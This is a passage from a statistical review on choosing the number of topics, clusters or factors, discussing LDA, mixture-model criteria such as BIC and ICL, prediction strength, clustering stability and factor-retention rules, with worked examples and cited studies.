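Some of the errors came from the fitting procedure rather than the likelihood. In tests with ten languages and K = 10, the correct model had the highest likelihood, but the standard algorithm found it only about 20% of the time when the languages were equally common, and about 2% when two of them dominated. A better search would not fix all the errors. In a test with 20 true topics, the researchers started LDA from the correct answer plus four tiny topics of one word each. LDA enlarged the tiny topics, which improved the likelihood but worsened the match with the true topics.

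The team's own method, TopicMapping, first groups words that appear in the same documents more often than expected by chance. It recovered the six journals almost perfectly without being given their number. Within a single astronomy journal, however, it found one topic at a 5% significance threshold and several, including star clusters and planetary orbits, at 1%, so the analyst still has to decide how fine the topics should be.

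### Letting topics differ in size

LDA usually assumes in advance that all topics are equally common. Wallach, Mimno and McCallum (2009), in *Rethinking LDA*, compared this symmetric prior with an asymmetric one, which learns from the collection that some topics are more common than others. In both cases, the probability that the next word in document d comes from topic t is

$$P(t\mid d)=\frac{N_{t\mid d}+\alpha m_t}{N_d+\alpha}$$

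N_d is the number of words in the document so far, and N_{t|d} is how many of them the model has assigned to topic t. The prior gives topic t an expected share m_t of the words, and α sets the weight of that share. In a model of patent abstracts on carbon nanotechnology with a symmetric prior, αm_t was 0.08 for all 50 topics. With an asymmetric prior, it was 0.895 for a topic of words like "the" and "of", and 0.061 for one about fullerenes, a type of carbon molecule.

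An asymmetric prior also removes the advantage of splitting English in the three-language example. The model now has to account for which dialect each English document uses. This reduces predictive fit by about 0.67 per document, more than the 0.48 gained from the split.

Wallach and colleagues then raised K from 25 to 100. With the asymmetric prior, 80% of the words in the largest topic ended up in seven topics, whereas the symmetric prior spread them over many more. New topics seemed to "nibble away" at existing ones instead of dividing them evenly. Wallach and colleagues concluded that having too many topics is less risky than having too few.

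This evidence is useful but limited. The researchers had left common words in the patents, so the largest topic was probably the one with "the" and "of", which readers care about least. Held-out fit was best at 100 topics with either prior, so the asymmetric prior makes surplus topics less harmful but does not show the analyst how many topics to use. Lancichinetti and colleagues found that a version of LDA with this prior did better on the language test, but still performed poorly when there were many documents and the languages differed in size.

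### How surplus topics slow learning

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Limiting Factors of Topic Modeling via Posterior Contraction Analysis*, warn against choosing far too many topics. They studied how quickly LDA's topics approach the true ones as the number of documents D and their length N increase. Under certain conditions, the error is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log D}{D}+\frac{\log N}{N}+\frac{\log N}{D}\right)^{r}$$

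The exponent r is 1/2 if K is correct, or if the analyst can assume a minimum distance between topics. If K is too large and the analyst can't assume this, r falls to 1/(2(K − 1)). To halve the bound, the quantity in brackets must shrink fourfold when r is 1/2, but about 260,000-fold when r is 1/(2(K − 1)) and K = 10.

These are worst-case guarantees, and learning can be faster in practice. But simulations with three true topics showed the same pattern. When the number and length of documents both doubled, the error roughly halved with K = 3 and fell by less than a quarter with K = 5.

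Tang and colleagues measured error by the worst match between true and learned topics. A single surplus topic that resembles no true topic can therefore produce a large error, even if the model has also found all the true ones. An exact copy of a true topic adds no error. These results are a reason to distrust some topics in an oversized model, but not necessarily all. Tang and colleagues also agree with Wallach and colleagues that with too few topics, some error remains however much data there is.

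Later theory is more encouraging. Do, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) find in *Dirichlet moment tensors and the correspondence between admixture and mixture of product models* that longer documents can make good estimates possible under minimal conditions, even when K is too large. *Efficient Topic Model Estimation under Heavy-Tailed Document Lengths* (2026) proposes a way to find K without a prediction test. If the model is right, a matrix that the analyst can estimate from the documents has exactly K non-zero eigenvalues. With a finite sample, the analyst still has to judge which eigenvalues are close enough to zero.

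### Kinds of masculinity in 150 novels

Wang (2026) had to choose K, the number of topics, for a collection with no planted value. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* examines how the portrayal of men changed in 150 British and American novels published between 1771 and 1930. Wang divided the novels into passages of about 500 words, kept the 22,197 that mention male characters more than female ones, and fitted a structural topic model. This relative of LDA can relate how common a topic is to facts about the document, here the year of publication and the author's gender.

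Wang fitted models with 2 to 15 topics. For both scores in the table, values closer to zero are better.

| K | Held-out likelihood | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8.212 | −50.30 |
| 5 | −8.130 | −59.44 |
| 9 | −8.077 | −66.40 |
| 10 | −8.072 | −70.48 |
| 12 | −8.059 | −73.55 |
| 15 | −8.039 | −74.23 |

Held-out likelihood improved up to 15 topics. Coherence was best with very few topics and had smaller peaks at 5 and 9. Wang chose 12, although neither score peaks there. The likelihood curve does not flatten at 12 either, since each topic added between 12 and 15 improved prediction about as much as each one added between 10 and 12.

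Wang chose 12 for a historical reason. It was the smallest K at which kinds of masculinity that scholars already recognise had separate topics. With 10 or fewer, chivalric and Christian manhood shared a topic, and the country squire did not appear. Wang merged two of the 12 topics by hand, one about the sea and one about the frontier, because they seemed to describe the same adventurous man in different settings. Wang also set aside five topics that were not about kinds of men, such as Gothic settings and colloquial dialogue, which left six kinds of masculinity.

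Wang presents the match with earlier scholarship as support for the model, which started without a list of masculine words. But the same scholarship determined K. If a researcher looks for the first model that separates chivalric from Christian manhood, the separation is not independent evidence that the novels distinguish them. The match is still some evidence, because the search could have failed if no model had a topic with "knight", "sword" and "castle" among its words. A stronger test would be to choose K using half the novels and check whether the same topics appear in the other half, or to ask readers who don't know the labels to sort the passages.

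The historical trends are better evidence, since Wang did not choose K to produce them. At every K from 7 to 12, commercial and adventurous masculinity became more common, while chivalric and gentlemanly masculinity became less common. Wang also reports that the country squire declined over the same range of K, which is hard to interpret if that topic is missing when K is 10 or lower. The frontier topic alone grew from 1.4% to 20.4%, more than any other kind of masculinity, so the main finding does not depend on merging it with the sea topic.

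These figures depend on both K and the model. Phelan and Campbell (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse*, argue that the many approximations needed to fit structural topic models raise doubts about conclusions drawn from them. Using 12 topics to measure categories that historians already have is reasonable, but doing so provides only weak evidence that fiction contains just those categories.

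### Stability and agreement with human labels

Another way to compare values of K is to check whether a model finds the same topics on each run, and whether those topics match labels that people assigned for other reasons. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), Hoyle and colleagues fitted LDA and four neural models ten times at each K, with different settings each time. The table shows LDA, the neural model D-VAE and a contextualised topic model, which also uses document embeddings from a language model. A lower distance between runs means the topics are more stable, and a higher adjusted Rand index (ARI) means they match the labels more closely.

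| Measure | Model | K = 25 | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between runs, bills | LDA | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| | Contextualised | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | D-VAE | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| ARI, bills (114 labels) | LDA | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| | Contextualised | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| | D-VAE | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| ARI, Wikipedia (279 labels) | LDA | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
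| | Contextualised | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| | D-VAE | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

On the congressional bills, LDA was more stable at its worst K than either neural model at its best. Its topics were most stable at K = 25 but matched the labels best at K = 50. On Wikipedia, the contextualised model matched the labels best at K = 200, the largest value tested.

LDA agreed best with the labels when it had far fewer topics than there were labels. If some official categories are much larger than others, one would expect this from a model that splits large topics before it separates small ones. By the time such a model has as many topics as there are labels, it will have split many of the large categories.

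Combining the topics from all ten runs gave better agreement than the median run in 97% of comparisons. Combining runs makes the result depend less on one lucky or unlucky run, but Hoyle and colleagues still considered the choice of K an open problem.

### Asking a language model to choose

Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, tried to use ChatGPT to choose the number of topics. They fitted 20 LDA models to each of two collections, with between 20 and 400 topics, and tested two methods. In the first, ChatGPT rated how well a topic's top words belonged together. In the second, it labelled each topic's ten most representative documents, and the researchers measured the purity of those labels within the topic.

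Purity tracked agreement with human labels, but the word ratings did not. On the bills, the word ratings were best at 100 topics and purity was best at 20. Agreement with the 21 broad human categories, measured by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), was also best at 20 topics. With the 114 narrow categories, the best number was 50, so the choice depends on which set of human labels the analyst wants to match.

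The prompt told ChatGPT whether to use broad or narrow labels and gave examples of the human categories, so ChatGPT did not work out the right level of detail on its own. The researchers also used the bills to develop the prompt, which makes the Wikipedia results a fairer test. Purity does not directly penalise splitting, so its agreement with ARI may not hold for other collections. Stammbach and colleagues say that no number of topics is optimal without a purpose, and they present their method as a way to build that purpose into the choice.

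Analysts have since used language models in other ways. *Modeling User Redemption Behavior in Complex Incentive Digital Environment* (2025) used GPT-4o to suggest labels for LDA models with 30, 50 and 100 topics, based on each topic's top words. The researchers reviewed the labels and chose the 30-topic model. This method relies on human judgement but uses only the top words, which were the less reliable guide in the ChatGPT experiment. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) adds scores for repetition within topics and for how distinct topics are from one another. The distinctness score could help detect splitting.

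Language models can also write the topics, but someone still has to choose how many. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o proposed topics for 214,646 claims at several values of K, and the researchers chose K = 8 because the coherence curves bent there. Asking for as many topics as possible does not avoid the problem, since *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025) warns that a long list may describe the same theme several times.

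*Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (2025) suggests training a model on earlier collections and their optimal numbers of topics, then using it to predict the best number for a new collection. The model would learn whatever definition of "optimal" the researchers had used for the earlier collections, whether that was predictive fit, coherence or agreement with people.

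## Do clusters chosen by fit match classes people recognise?

Cluster analysis allows a more direct test than topic modelling, because each item belongs to a single group and many datasets come with classes assigned by experts, such as species or cell types. But even someone who knew the data's exact distribution could be unsure how many clusters there are.

### One distribution, several groupings

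*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2018) describes a mixture of five bell curves in two dimensions. Two of the curves have the same centre but different shapes, so the density has only four peaks. Two of these peaks have no deep valley between them, so a person looking for separate dense regions would count three clusters. K-means with K = 5 divides the data differently again, because it groups items only by their closeness to a cluster centre. Perfect predictive fit would not help an analyst choose between these answers, since they all describe the same distribution.

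Hennig argues that the same data can have several valid clusterings because people use clusters for different purposes. Someone may want similar items within each cluster (homogeneity), clear gaps between clusters (separation), or one central item that represents each cluster well. These aims can conflict. Suppose some points form a ball and others form a wide ring around it. The ball and the ring are well separated, but points on opposite sides of the ring are further from each other than from the ball. Keeping only similar points together would therefore require cutting the ring into pieces.

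Someone browsing an image database by looking at one picture per cluster needs clusters with good central examples. Biologists who use genetic data to identify species care more about gaps. Akhanli and Hennig (2020) explain in *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters by aggregation of calibrated clustering validity indexes* that a gap within a supposed species could mean that its two parts do not exchange genes. They also note that homogeneity is easier to achieve with many clusters and separation with few, so the choice of K depends on how much weight the analyst gives each.

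The opposing view is that populations contain real groups and that the analyst's job is to estimate them. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) take this view in the theory of *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, where they assume a true grouping and measure errors against it. The view is natural for species, because whether animals interbreed does not depend on how anyone clusters them.

Hennig agrees that reality limits which groupings work and that some distinctions seem inescapable. But animals can also be grouped by sex, by family or by subspecies, so researchers still have to say which real groups they are looking for. This seems right, and researchers can still estimate the groups once they have specified them. The two views differ little when groups are compact and far apart, because most definitions of a cluster then pick out the same groups.

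### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

In 2002, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg studied clustering methods that take the distances between items and return a grouping, including the number of groups. He proved that no such method can meet all three of a set of requirements that each sound reasonable.

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
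- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, some set of distances leads the method to return it.
- **Consistency:** if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the method returns the same grouping.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency cannot all hold. By richness, the method puts all items in one group for some set of distances, A, and puts every item in its own group for another set, B. Shrinking all the distances in B by the same factor, until each is smaller than the corresponding distance in A, still leaves every item separate, by scale invariance. But moving the items in A's single group closer together can produce the same distances, so by consistency the method must put all items in one group.

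The contradiction arises because the method chooses K itself. If the analyst fixes K, and richness covers only groupings with K groups, some methods meet all three requirements. One is single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest.

Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David replied in 2008 that Kleinberg's consistency requirement is too strict. Suppose there are four groups, and two of them move far away from the other two. The four groups are still at least as well separated as before, but two large groups may now be a better description. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore set requirements for scores that rate groupings, instead of for methods that choose one. In the example, the score of the four-group solution must not get worse, but the score of the two-group solution may improve by more. They proved that the requirements are compatible in this form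 and that several different scores satisfy them. Sensible clustering is therefore possible despite Kleinberg's theorem, but the requirements don't determine which score an analyst should use.

### When one cluster needs several bell curves

A mixture model's components are the pieces from which it builds the distribution, and they need not be clusters in any ordinary sense. As the enzyme data showed, a mixture may use several bell curves for one skewed group, and BIC counts the curves. To count clusters instead, Christophe Biernacki, Gilles Celeux and Gérard Govaert proposed the integrated completed likelihood (ICL) in 2000. Lower values are again better, but ICL adds a charge to BIC for overlap between components:

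$$\mathrm{ICL}\approx\mathrm{BIC}+2E$$

$$E=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}t_{ik}\log t_{ik}$$

Here t_ik is the probability, under the fitted model, that item i came from component k. The entropy E measures how uncertain the assignment of items to components is. An item that certainly belongs to one component adds nothing to ICL, one with probabilities of 99% and 1% adds about 0.11, and one equally likely to belong to either of two components adds 1.39. In the earlier example with 2,225 points, the BIC penalty for another two-dimensional bell curve was about 46. If the new curve left 100 points each equally likely to belong to either of two components, ICL would add another 139 to that penalty.

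*Combining Mixture Components for Clustering* (Baudry, Raftery and colleagues, 2010) compared BIC and ICL on 600 simulated points from six bell curves. Four of the curves formed two crosses, so a person would see four groups. BIC chose six components, the correct number, and ICL chose four. The researchers then fitted only curves whose long axes ran horizontally or vertically, although two of the true curves were tilted. BIC now chose ten components, while ICL still chose four.

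Celeux and colleagues warn that ICL can also miss real groups, choosing too few components when the true ones overlap. *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood* (2012) adds that an analyst may want to separate two overlapping groups with very different shapes, as BIC tends to do. Recent work still supports ICL. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) calls it more adequate than BIC for choosing the number of clusters, and *Turtle shell clustering* (2026) gives a simulated example in which BIC puts similar observations into different clusters.

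### Merging components

Baudry and colleagues suggest using BIC to find a mixture that fits well, then merging components that describe the same cluster. Each step merges the two components that lower the entropy most when combined. An item's probability of belonging to the merged cluster is the sum of its probabilities for those two components. In the example with the crosses, the entropy fell from 122 with six clusters to 41 with five and 5 with four. The four-cluster solution put only three of the 600 points in the wrong group.

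Merging changes how the analyst groups components into clusters, but not the fitted distribution. Every solution from six clusters down to one therefore predicts new data equally well, so predictive fit cannot be used to choose between them. Baudry and colleagues recommend choosing one using subject knowledge, or automatically by finding a bend in the entropy curve.

They tried both on blood samples from a patient with graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the recipient's body, and from a control patient. The data were measurements of four markers on each cell, with 9,083 cells from the first patient and 6,809 from the control.

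| Sample | BIC | ICL | Merged, automatic rule | Merged, biological judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with the disease | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Control | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

An earlier manual analysis of the patient's sample had suggested six groups of cells with the marker CD3. ICL's nine clusters included only five such groups, whereas the nine merged clusters included six. In the control sample, both BIC and ICL found a cluster of a cell type that earlier studies had found only in patients with the disease. This cluster disappeared when the researchers merged down to three clusters, fewer than the six that the automatic rule suggested.

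The researchers therefore chose K = 3 based on what biologists already knew. As with Wang's 12 topics in the study of masculinity, agreement with earlier findings is not independent evidence for them.

Hennig (2010), in *Methods for merging Gaussian mixture components*, argues that the data cannot determine which components to merge, so every merging rule depends on someone's idea of a cluster. One rule might merge components that together have a single peak, while another might merge those whose members are easy to confuse. *Identifying Mixtures of Mixtures Using Bayesian Estimation*, which proposes a competing method, reports that Baudry's merging procedure put almost all of a yeast dataset into one cluster, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) below zero, which is worse than chance. A rule that merges overlapping components would probably do badly wherever the classes themselves overlap.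 Analysts still use the general approach. *Hierarchical clustering with maximum density paths and mixture models* (2025), for example, starts with too many heavy-tailed components and merges them step by step.

### Prediction strength

Tibshirani and Walther proposed a different predictive test, which asks whether clusters from one half of the data predict which items belong together in the other half. The analyst first splits the data at random into a training half and a test half and divides each into K clusters. Next, the analyst assigns every test item to the nearest training centre. For each test cluster, the analyst then calculates the share of its pairs of items that the training centres also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares:

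$$ps(K)=\min_{1\le j\le K}\;\frac{1}{n_j(n_j-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'\in A_j}D_{ii'}$$

A_j is the set of n_j items in test cluster j, and D_{ii'} is 1 if the training centres put items i and i' together and 0 otherwise. Suppose a test cluster has ten items, and the training centres put six of them in one cluster and four in another. Then 21 of the 45 pairs stay together, a share of 0.47. The analyst averages the prediction strength over several random splits and chooses the largest K for which it is at least 0.8 or 0.9.

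Using the lowest share rather than the average matters when there are many clusters. If there are ten true groups and K is 11, nine groups may return intact while one splits unpredictably, and the average would still be high.

The method mainly detects clusters that have been wrongly split. Tibshirani and Walther divide clustering errors into pairs that are wrongly put together and pairs that are wrongly separated. Comparing the two halves gave a reasonable estimate of wrongly separated pairs but a poor estimate of pairs wrongly put together, which is why they take the largest K that passes the threshold.

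They tested the method with k-means on 50 simulated datasets of each kind:

| Simulated data | True K | Correct, out of 50 | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups, ten dimensions | 1 | 50 | None |
| Three groups, two dimensions | 3 | 49 | 4 |
| Four groups, three dimensions | 4 | 50 | None |
| Three groups, 1,000 dimensions | 3 | 50 | None |
| Four poorly separated groups | 4 | 1 | 1 |
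| Two elongated groups | 2 | 27 | 4 |
| Two close, elongated groups | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Prediction strength did very well with round, well-separated groups. When the groups overlapped, it usually found only one cluster, and no other method in the comparison did well either. With elongated groups, it often chose four clusters. K-means tends to produce round clusters, so it probably cut each long group across the middle, in roughly the same place in both halves of the data.

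Tibshirani and Walther also applied prediction strength to gene activity in 85 breast cancer patients, whom earlier researchers had divided into four named classes. With hierarchical clustering, prediction strength was 0.53 for two clusters and 0.34 for four, so the method would have reported a single cluster. When they compared the classes in pairs using k-means, one pair had a prediction strength of 0.92 and another only 0.59. These results illustrate that some named classes can be much easier to recover than others, but they are not a fair test of the four classes, because Tibshirani and Walther used different genes and a different clustering method from the original study.

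### Stable clusters that are not groups

Prediction strength is a form of stability, which is how consistently the same clusters return in new samples. Analysts often choose the K with the most stable clusters because they expect a wrong K to make the algorithm split or merge groups at random. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proved that this reasoning fails for methods such as k-means when the sample is large. If a single grouping of the population minimises the method's error, the method will find nearly the same grouping in every large sample, whether or not K is sensible.

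Their simplest example is data spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no groups. For any K, the best k-means solution cuts this range into K equal pieces, so every K is stable. Prediction strength would also approach 1 for every K. Tibshirani and Walther proved that their method finds the true number of groups in large samples, but only for well-separated round balls in at least two dimensions. An extra cluster then cuts a ball through its centre at a random angle, so the cuts in the two halves of the data rarely match. The cuts are more likely to match in a long, thin group, which has an obvious place to cut.

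A very small change in the data can also make the wrong K stable. Suppose half the data lie evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16, so that a person would see two groups. With K = 3, k-means has to split one of the groups, and both choices are equally good, so the result varies from sample to sample. If slightly more than half the data lie in the upper group, a person would still see two groups, but splitting the upper one is always better in large samples, so K = 3 becomes stable.

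Choosing the most stable clustering can also give too few clusters. Akhanli and Hennig point out that if four clear clusters form two well-separated pairs, the two-cluster solution may be even more stable than the four-cluster one.

Stability is still useful despite these results. Analysts have good reason to distrust clusters that change with every sample, and in small samples, chance variation may reveal which boundaries are poorly supported. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that a clustering is stable if little of the data lies near its boundaries, but a stable boundary may still run through a dense region.

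### Nine methods on thirty sets of known classes

Hennig (2021), in *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods*, tested how well clusters match recognised classes. The methods included k-means, three kinds of mixture model and three kinds of hierarchical clustering. Hennig applied them to 42 real datasets, 30 with known classes, and told each method how many clusters to find. The study therefore shows how well the methods recover classes when the number of clusters is already right, but not whether predictive fit can choose that number.

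The match was still weak, with an average ARI of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Taking the best method for each dataset raised the average to 0.46, but an analyst without the labels could not have known which method that was. Mixtures of bell curves had the highest ARI on eight datasets, more than any other method, though the mixture models and k-means differed only slightly compared with the variation between datasets.

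Hennig then asked whether qualities an analyst can measure without labels were associated with better recovery of the classes. To put these qualities on a common scale, Hennig compared each clustering with 200 random clusterings of the same data and with the results of the nine methods. The table shows the change in ARI for an improvement of one standard deviation in each quality, with the others held constant. A t value above about 2 or below about -2 suggests that the relationship is not due to chance.

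| Quality | Change in ARI | t |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of similar size | +0.088 | 4.69 |
| Bell-shaped clusters | +0.024 | 3.51 |
| Clusters reflect the distances between items | +0.020 | 2.43 |
| No wide gaps within clusters | +0.014 | 2.00 |
| Separation between clusters | −0.010 | −1.65 |
| Small average distance within clusters | −0.019 | −1.34 |
| Small maximum distance within clusters | −0.025 | −4.03 |

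Similar size had the strongest relationship, but this may partly reflect how people assembled the datasets. Eight of the 30 had classes of equal or nearly equal size by design, and without them the t value fell to 2.75. Similar size also tended to go with small average distances within clusters, so their effects are hard to separate. Hennig considers the result for bell-shaped clusters the only one that is safe to interpret. That result gives some support to fitting mixtures of bell curves, but the improvement of 0.024 is small.

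The results also depended on how Hennig measured the match. With another measure, variation of information, separation was the only quality clearly related to recovery. Variation of information favours clusterings that isolate a single outlier. For a dataset of 440 wholesale customers in two classes, the solution that scored best on this measure put 439 customers in one cluster and one in the other, and had an ARI of about 0.

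### Are class labels a fair test?

A low ARI can mean that the method failed or that the classes barely differ in the data. Companies that later go bankrupt, for example, may look like the rest in the available figures. On most of the qualities Hennig measured, the known classes scored worse on average than the random clusterings. The exceptions were how similar the clusters were in size and how bell-shaped they were. Real classes often overlap, but a clustering algorithm usually draws a boundary between clusters, which cuts off the tails of the classes.

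The labels may also record only one of several good groupings. Crabs can be grouped by species or by sex, and a method that finds the sexes would get a low score if the labels recorded species. Hennig argues that in some research, a grouping that differs from the known one is more interesting than one that reproduces it.

These are good objections to using labels to rank clustering methods in general. They matter less when the question is whether clusters match a particular set of concepts, because the labels record those concepts directly. An analyst could still check whether the data contain enough information to recover the concepts by training a classifier on the labels. If the classifier cannot tell the classes apart either, the clustering method is not the cause of the mismatch. If it can, but the clusters still don't match, the classes are present in the data and the method has found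 some other structure.

Newer methods can match labels more closely by using some of those labels earlier in the process. In 2026, Li, Nguyen and colleagues used labelled blood samples to choose how much misfit to tolerate. This is a sensible way to reproduce a classification that experts already use. Hennig's methods received only the number of classes, so comparing the two studies gives little evidence of whether clustering has improved since 2021.

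## Is the number of factors that predicts best the correct number?

Psychologists who develop a questionnaire usually have to decide how many factors lie behind people's answers. Too few factors can hide a trait that the questionnaire measures, and too many can split one trait into several. When researchers simulate answers from a factor model, the number of factors that predicts best is often the number they put in. With real answers, the number that predicts best can be much larger than the questionnaire's developers intended, and it tends to rise as more people respond.

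### Rules based on eigenvalues

Many rules for choosing the number of factors, K, use the eigenvalues of the variables' correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction in the data, after every variable has been scaled to have a variance of 1. Suppose four verbal tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, four mathematics tests do the same, and the verbal tests are uncorrelated with the mathematics tests. The eight eigenvalues are then 2.5, 2.5 and six values of 0.5.

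Henry Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should explain more variance than a single variable. It correctly gives two factors here, but it doesn't account for chance. If 24 variables are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 in the population, but in a sample of 120 people the largest will be about 2 and roughly ten will exceed 1. In the scree test, which Raymond Cattell proposed in 1966, the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, judges where the curve levels off, and keeps the factors before that point.

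Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, allows for chance by simulating many datasets of the same size with unrelated variables. The analyst keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the average first eigenvalue in the simulations, then compares the second eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first factor that falls short. Some versions use the 95th percentile instead of the average.

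This method can miss strongly correlated factors. If the verbal and mathematics factors in the example had a correlation of 0.8, the first two eigenvalues would be 4.1 and 0.9. With unrelated variables, the second eigenvalue is almost always above 1, so basic parallel analysis would find only one factor, however large the sample. *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules* (Caron, 2025) describes NEST, which avoids this problem. After finding one factor, NEST simulates data that contain that factor and checks whether the real second eigenvalue is larger than such data would typically produce.

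Under Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial (MAP) rule, the analyst removes components one at a time and chooses the number at which the average square of the remaining correlations is lowest. In the example with unrelated factors, this average falls from 0.107 at the start to 0.048 after two components, and rises when the analyst removes a third.

These rules can give very different numbers of factors. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) develops a questionnaire from 103 candidate items. Kaiser's rule gave eight factors for these items and parallel analysis gave six, but the researchers kept two because the eigenvalues fell from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third and then levelled off.

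### Fit indices and prediction

None of the rules above measures prediction. Some analysts instead fit a model at each K and compare how well the models fit. A popular index is the root mean square error of approximation:

$$\mathrm{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\max\left(\frac{F}{df}-\frac{1}{N-1},\;0\right)}$$

F is the misfit between the model and the sample, N is the number of people, and df is the number of variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters. Subtracting 1/(N − 1) removes the misfit that chance alone would produce on average, so RMSEA estimates how badly the model would fit the whole population. Analysts often choose the smallest K with an RMSEA below 0.05.

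AIC and cross-validation, by contrast, estimate how well the fitted model would predict a new sample.

### The nearest model and the best predictor

Preacher and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what they mean by the right number of factors before they choose a rule. They may want the number that is approximately correct, or the number that will predict new data best.

Preacher and colleagues use a framework by Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly to separate these goals. Σ₀ is the covariance matrix of the variables in the population. A model with K factors can usually only approximate Σ₀, and Σ̃₀ is its closest approximation. Fitting the model to a sample gives a third matrix, Σ̂.

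The discrepancy due to approximation (DA) is the difference between Σ₀ and Σ̃₀, which is the model's approximation error. The discrepancy due to estimation (DE) is its estimation error. The overall discrepancy (OD) is the difference between Σ₀ and Σ̂, so it determines how well the fitted model predicts new data. Apart from a remainder that becomes negligible in large samples,

$$\mathrm{OD}=\mathrm{DA}+\mathrm{DE}$$

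In a made-up questionnaire with 30 questions, three factors matter a lot and several others matter a little. Models with two, three, four and five factors have 89, 117, 144 and 170 free parameters. Each parameter adds roughly 1/N to DE. The DA values in the table are invented.

| Factors | DA | OD, N = 100 | OD, N = 500 | OD, N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
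| 4 | 0.22 | 1.66 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

With 100 people, a two-factor model predicts best even though it leaves out a factor that matters, because the sample is too small to estimate the third factor's loadings precisely. With 500 people, three factors predict best, and with 3,000, five do.

In very large samples DE almost disappears, so the model that predicts best is also the one closest to the population. That is why Preacher and colleagues say that the two goals converge as samples grow. But an extra factor never increases DA, so the closest model is always one with many factors. Their "approximately correct number" is instead a K that fits reasonably well, much better than K − 1 and not much worse than K + 1. In the table this number is three at every sample size, but with 3,000 people the model that predicts best has more than three factors.

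### Which criteria served which goal

Preacher and colleagues tested this with simulated data. They used 9, 12 or 15 variables and one to five major factors, which together explained 60% of the variance. They added many minor factors, so that a model with the right number of major factors still had an RMSEA of 0.05 in the population. For each of 12 combinations of variables and major factors, they created 1,000 populations, then drew samples of 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 people.

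They first checked how often each criterion found the number of major factors. In a second simulation, they drew two samples from each population, fitted the models to one, and recorded which K gave the highest likelihood on the other. The table compares the criteria on both goals. The lower bound of RMSEA is the lower end of its 90% confidence interval.

| Criterion | Finding the major factors | Finding the K that predicts best |
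|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of RMSEA | Good at every sample size | Too few in large samples |
| RMSEA | Too many with 100 people | Too few in large samples |
| BIC | Good, but too many with 3,000 people | Too few in large samples, but closer than RMSEA |
| AIC | Good with 100 people, far too many in larger samples | Best overall |

With 100 people, the K that predicted best was usually the number of major factors. This K rose with the sample size, sometimes substantially. When every model is only an approximation, a criterion for prediction should choose more factors as samples grow, although critics have complained that AIC does this.

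The results depend on the researchers' decision to call some factors major and others minor. In a real study nobody classifies the factors this way in advance, and a psychologist might be interested in a factor that explains little variance.

### Seven factors in a three-part questionnaire

Preacher and colleagues also analysed Colorado high school students' answers to a 1969 questionnaire about their values. Its 30 questions covered academic achievement, getting along with others and independence, so its designers expected three factors. Preacher and colleagues fitted models to the answers of 212 students and tested them on those of another 213.

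BIC selected three factors, RMSEA five and AIC eight. Seven factors predicted the second group of students best. The paper describes the lower bound of RMSEA as favouring three factors, but with three factors that bound was 0.051, just above the cutoff, so the rule strictly gives four.

Seven factors predicted best, but their log-likelihood was only about 0.1 per student higher than that of three factors, summed over 30 answers. Five factors also predicted slightly worse than four, so another random split of the students might have given a different best number.

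With three factors, most of the questionnaire's questions loaded most strongly on the factor they were meant to measure. When a fourth factor was added, seven questions loaded most strongly on the new one: three about achievement, two about other people and two about independence. Preacher and colleagues thought this factor might have its own interpretation, but found the loadings hard to interpret when there were many factors. If the two goals lead to different numbers of factors, they recommend the one that predicts better, as long as the model fits acceptably and people can still interpret its factors.

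### Predicting each answer from the others

Haslbeck and van Bork (2024), in *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, propose choosing K directly by out-of-sample prediction error. Their method relies on cross-validation. A model fitted to the training data implies a correlation between every pair of variables, and these correlations determine the best way to predict each variable from all the others:

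$$\hat{x}_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\omega_{ij}}{\omega_{ii}}\,x_j$$

Here the variables are standardised, and ω_ij is an entry of the inverse of the model's implied correlation matrix. The analyst uses this formula to predict the held-out people's scores and chooses the K with the smallest average squared error.

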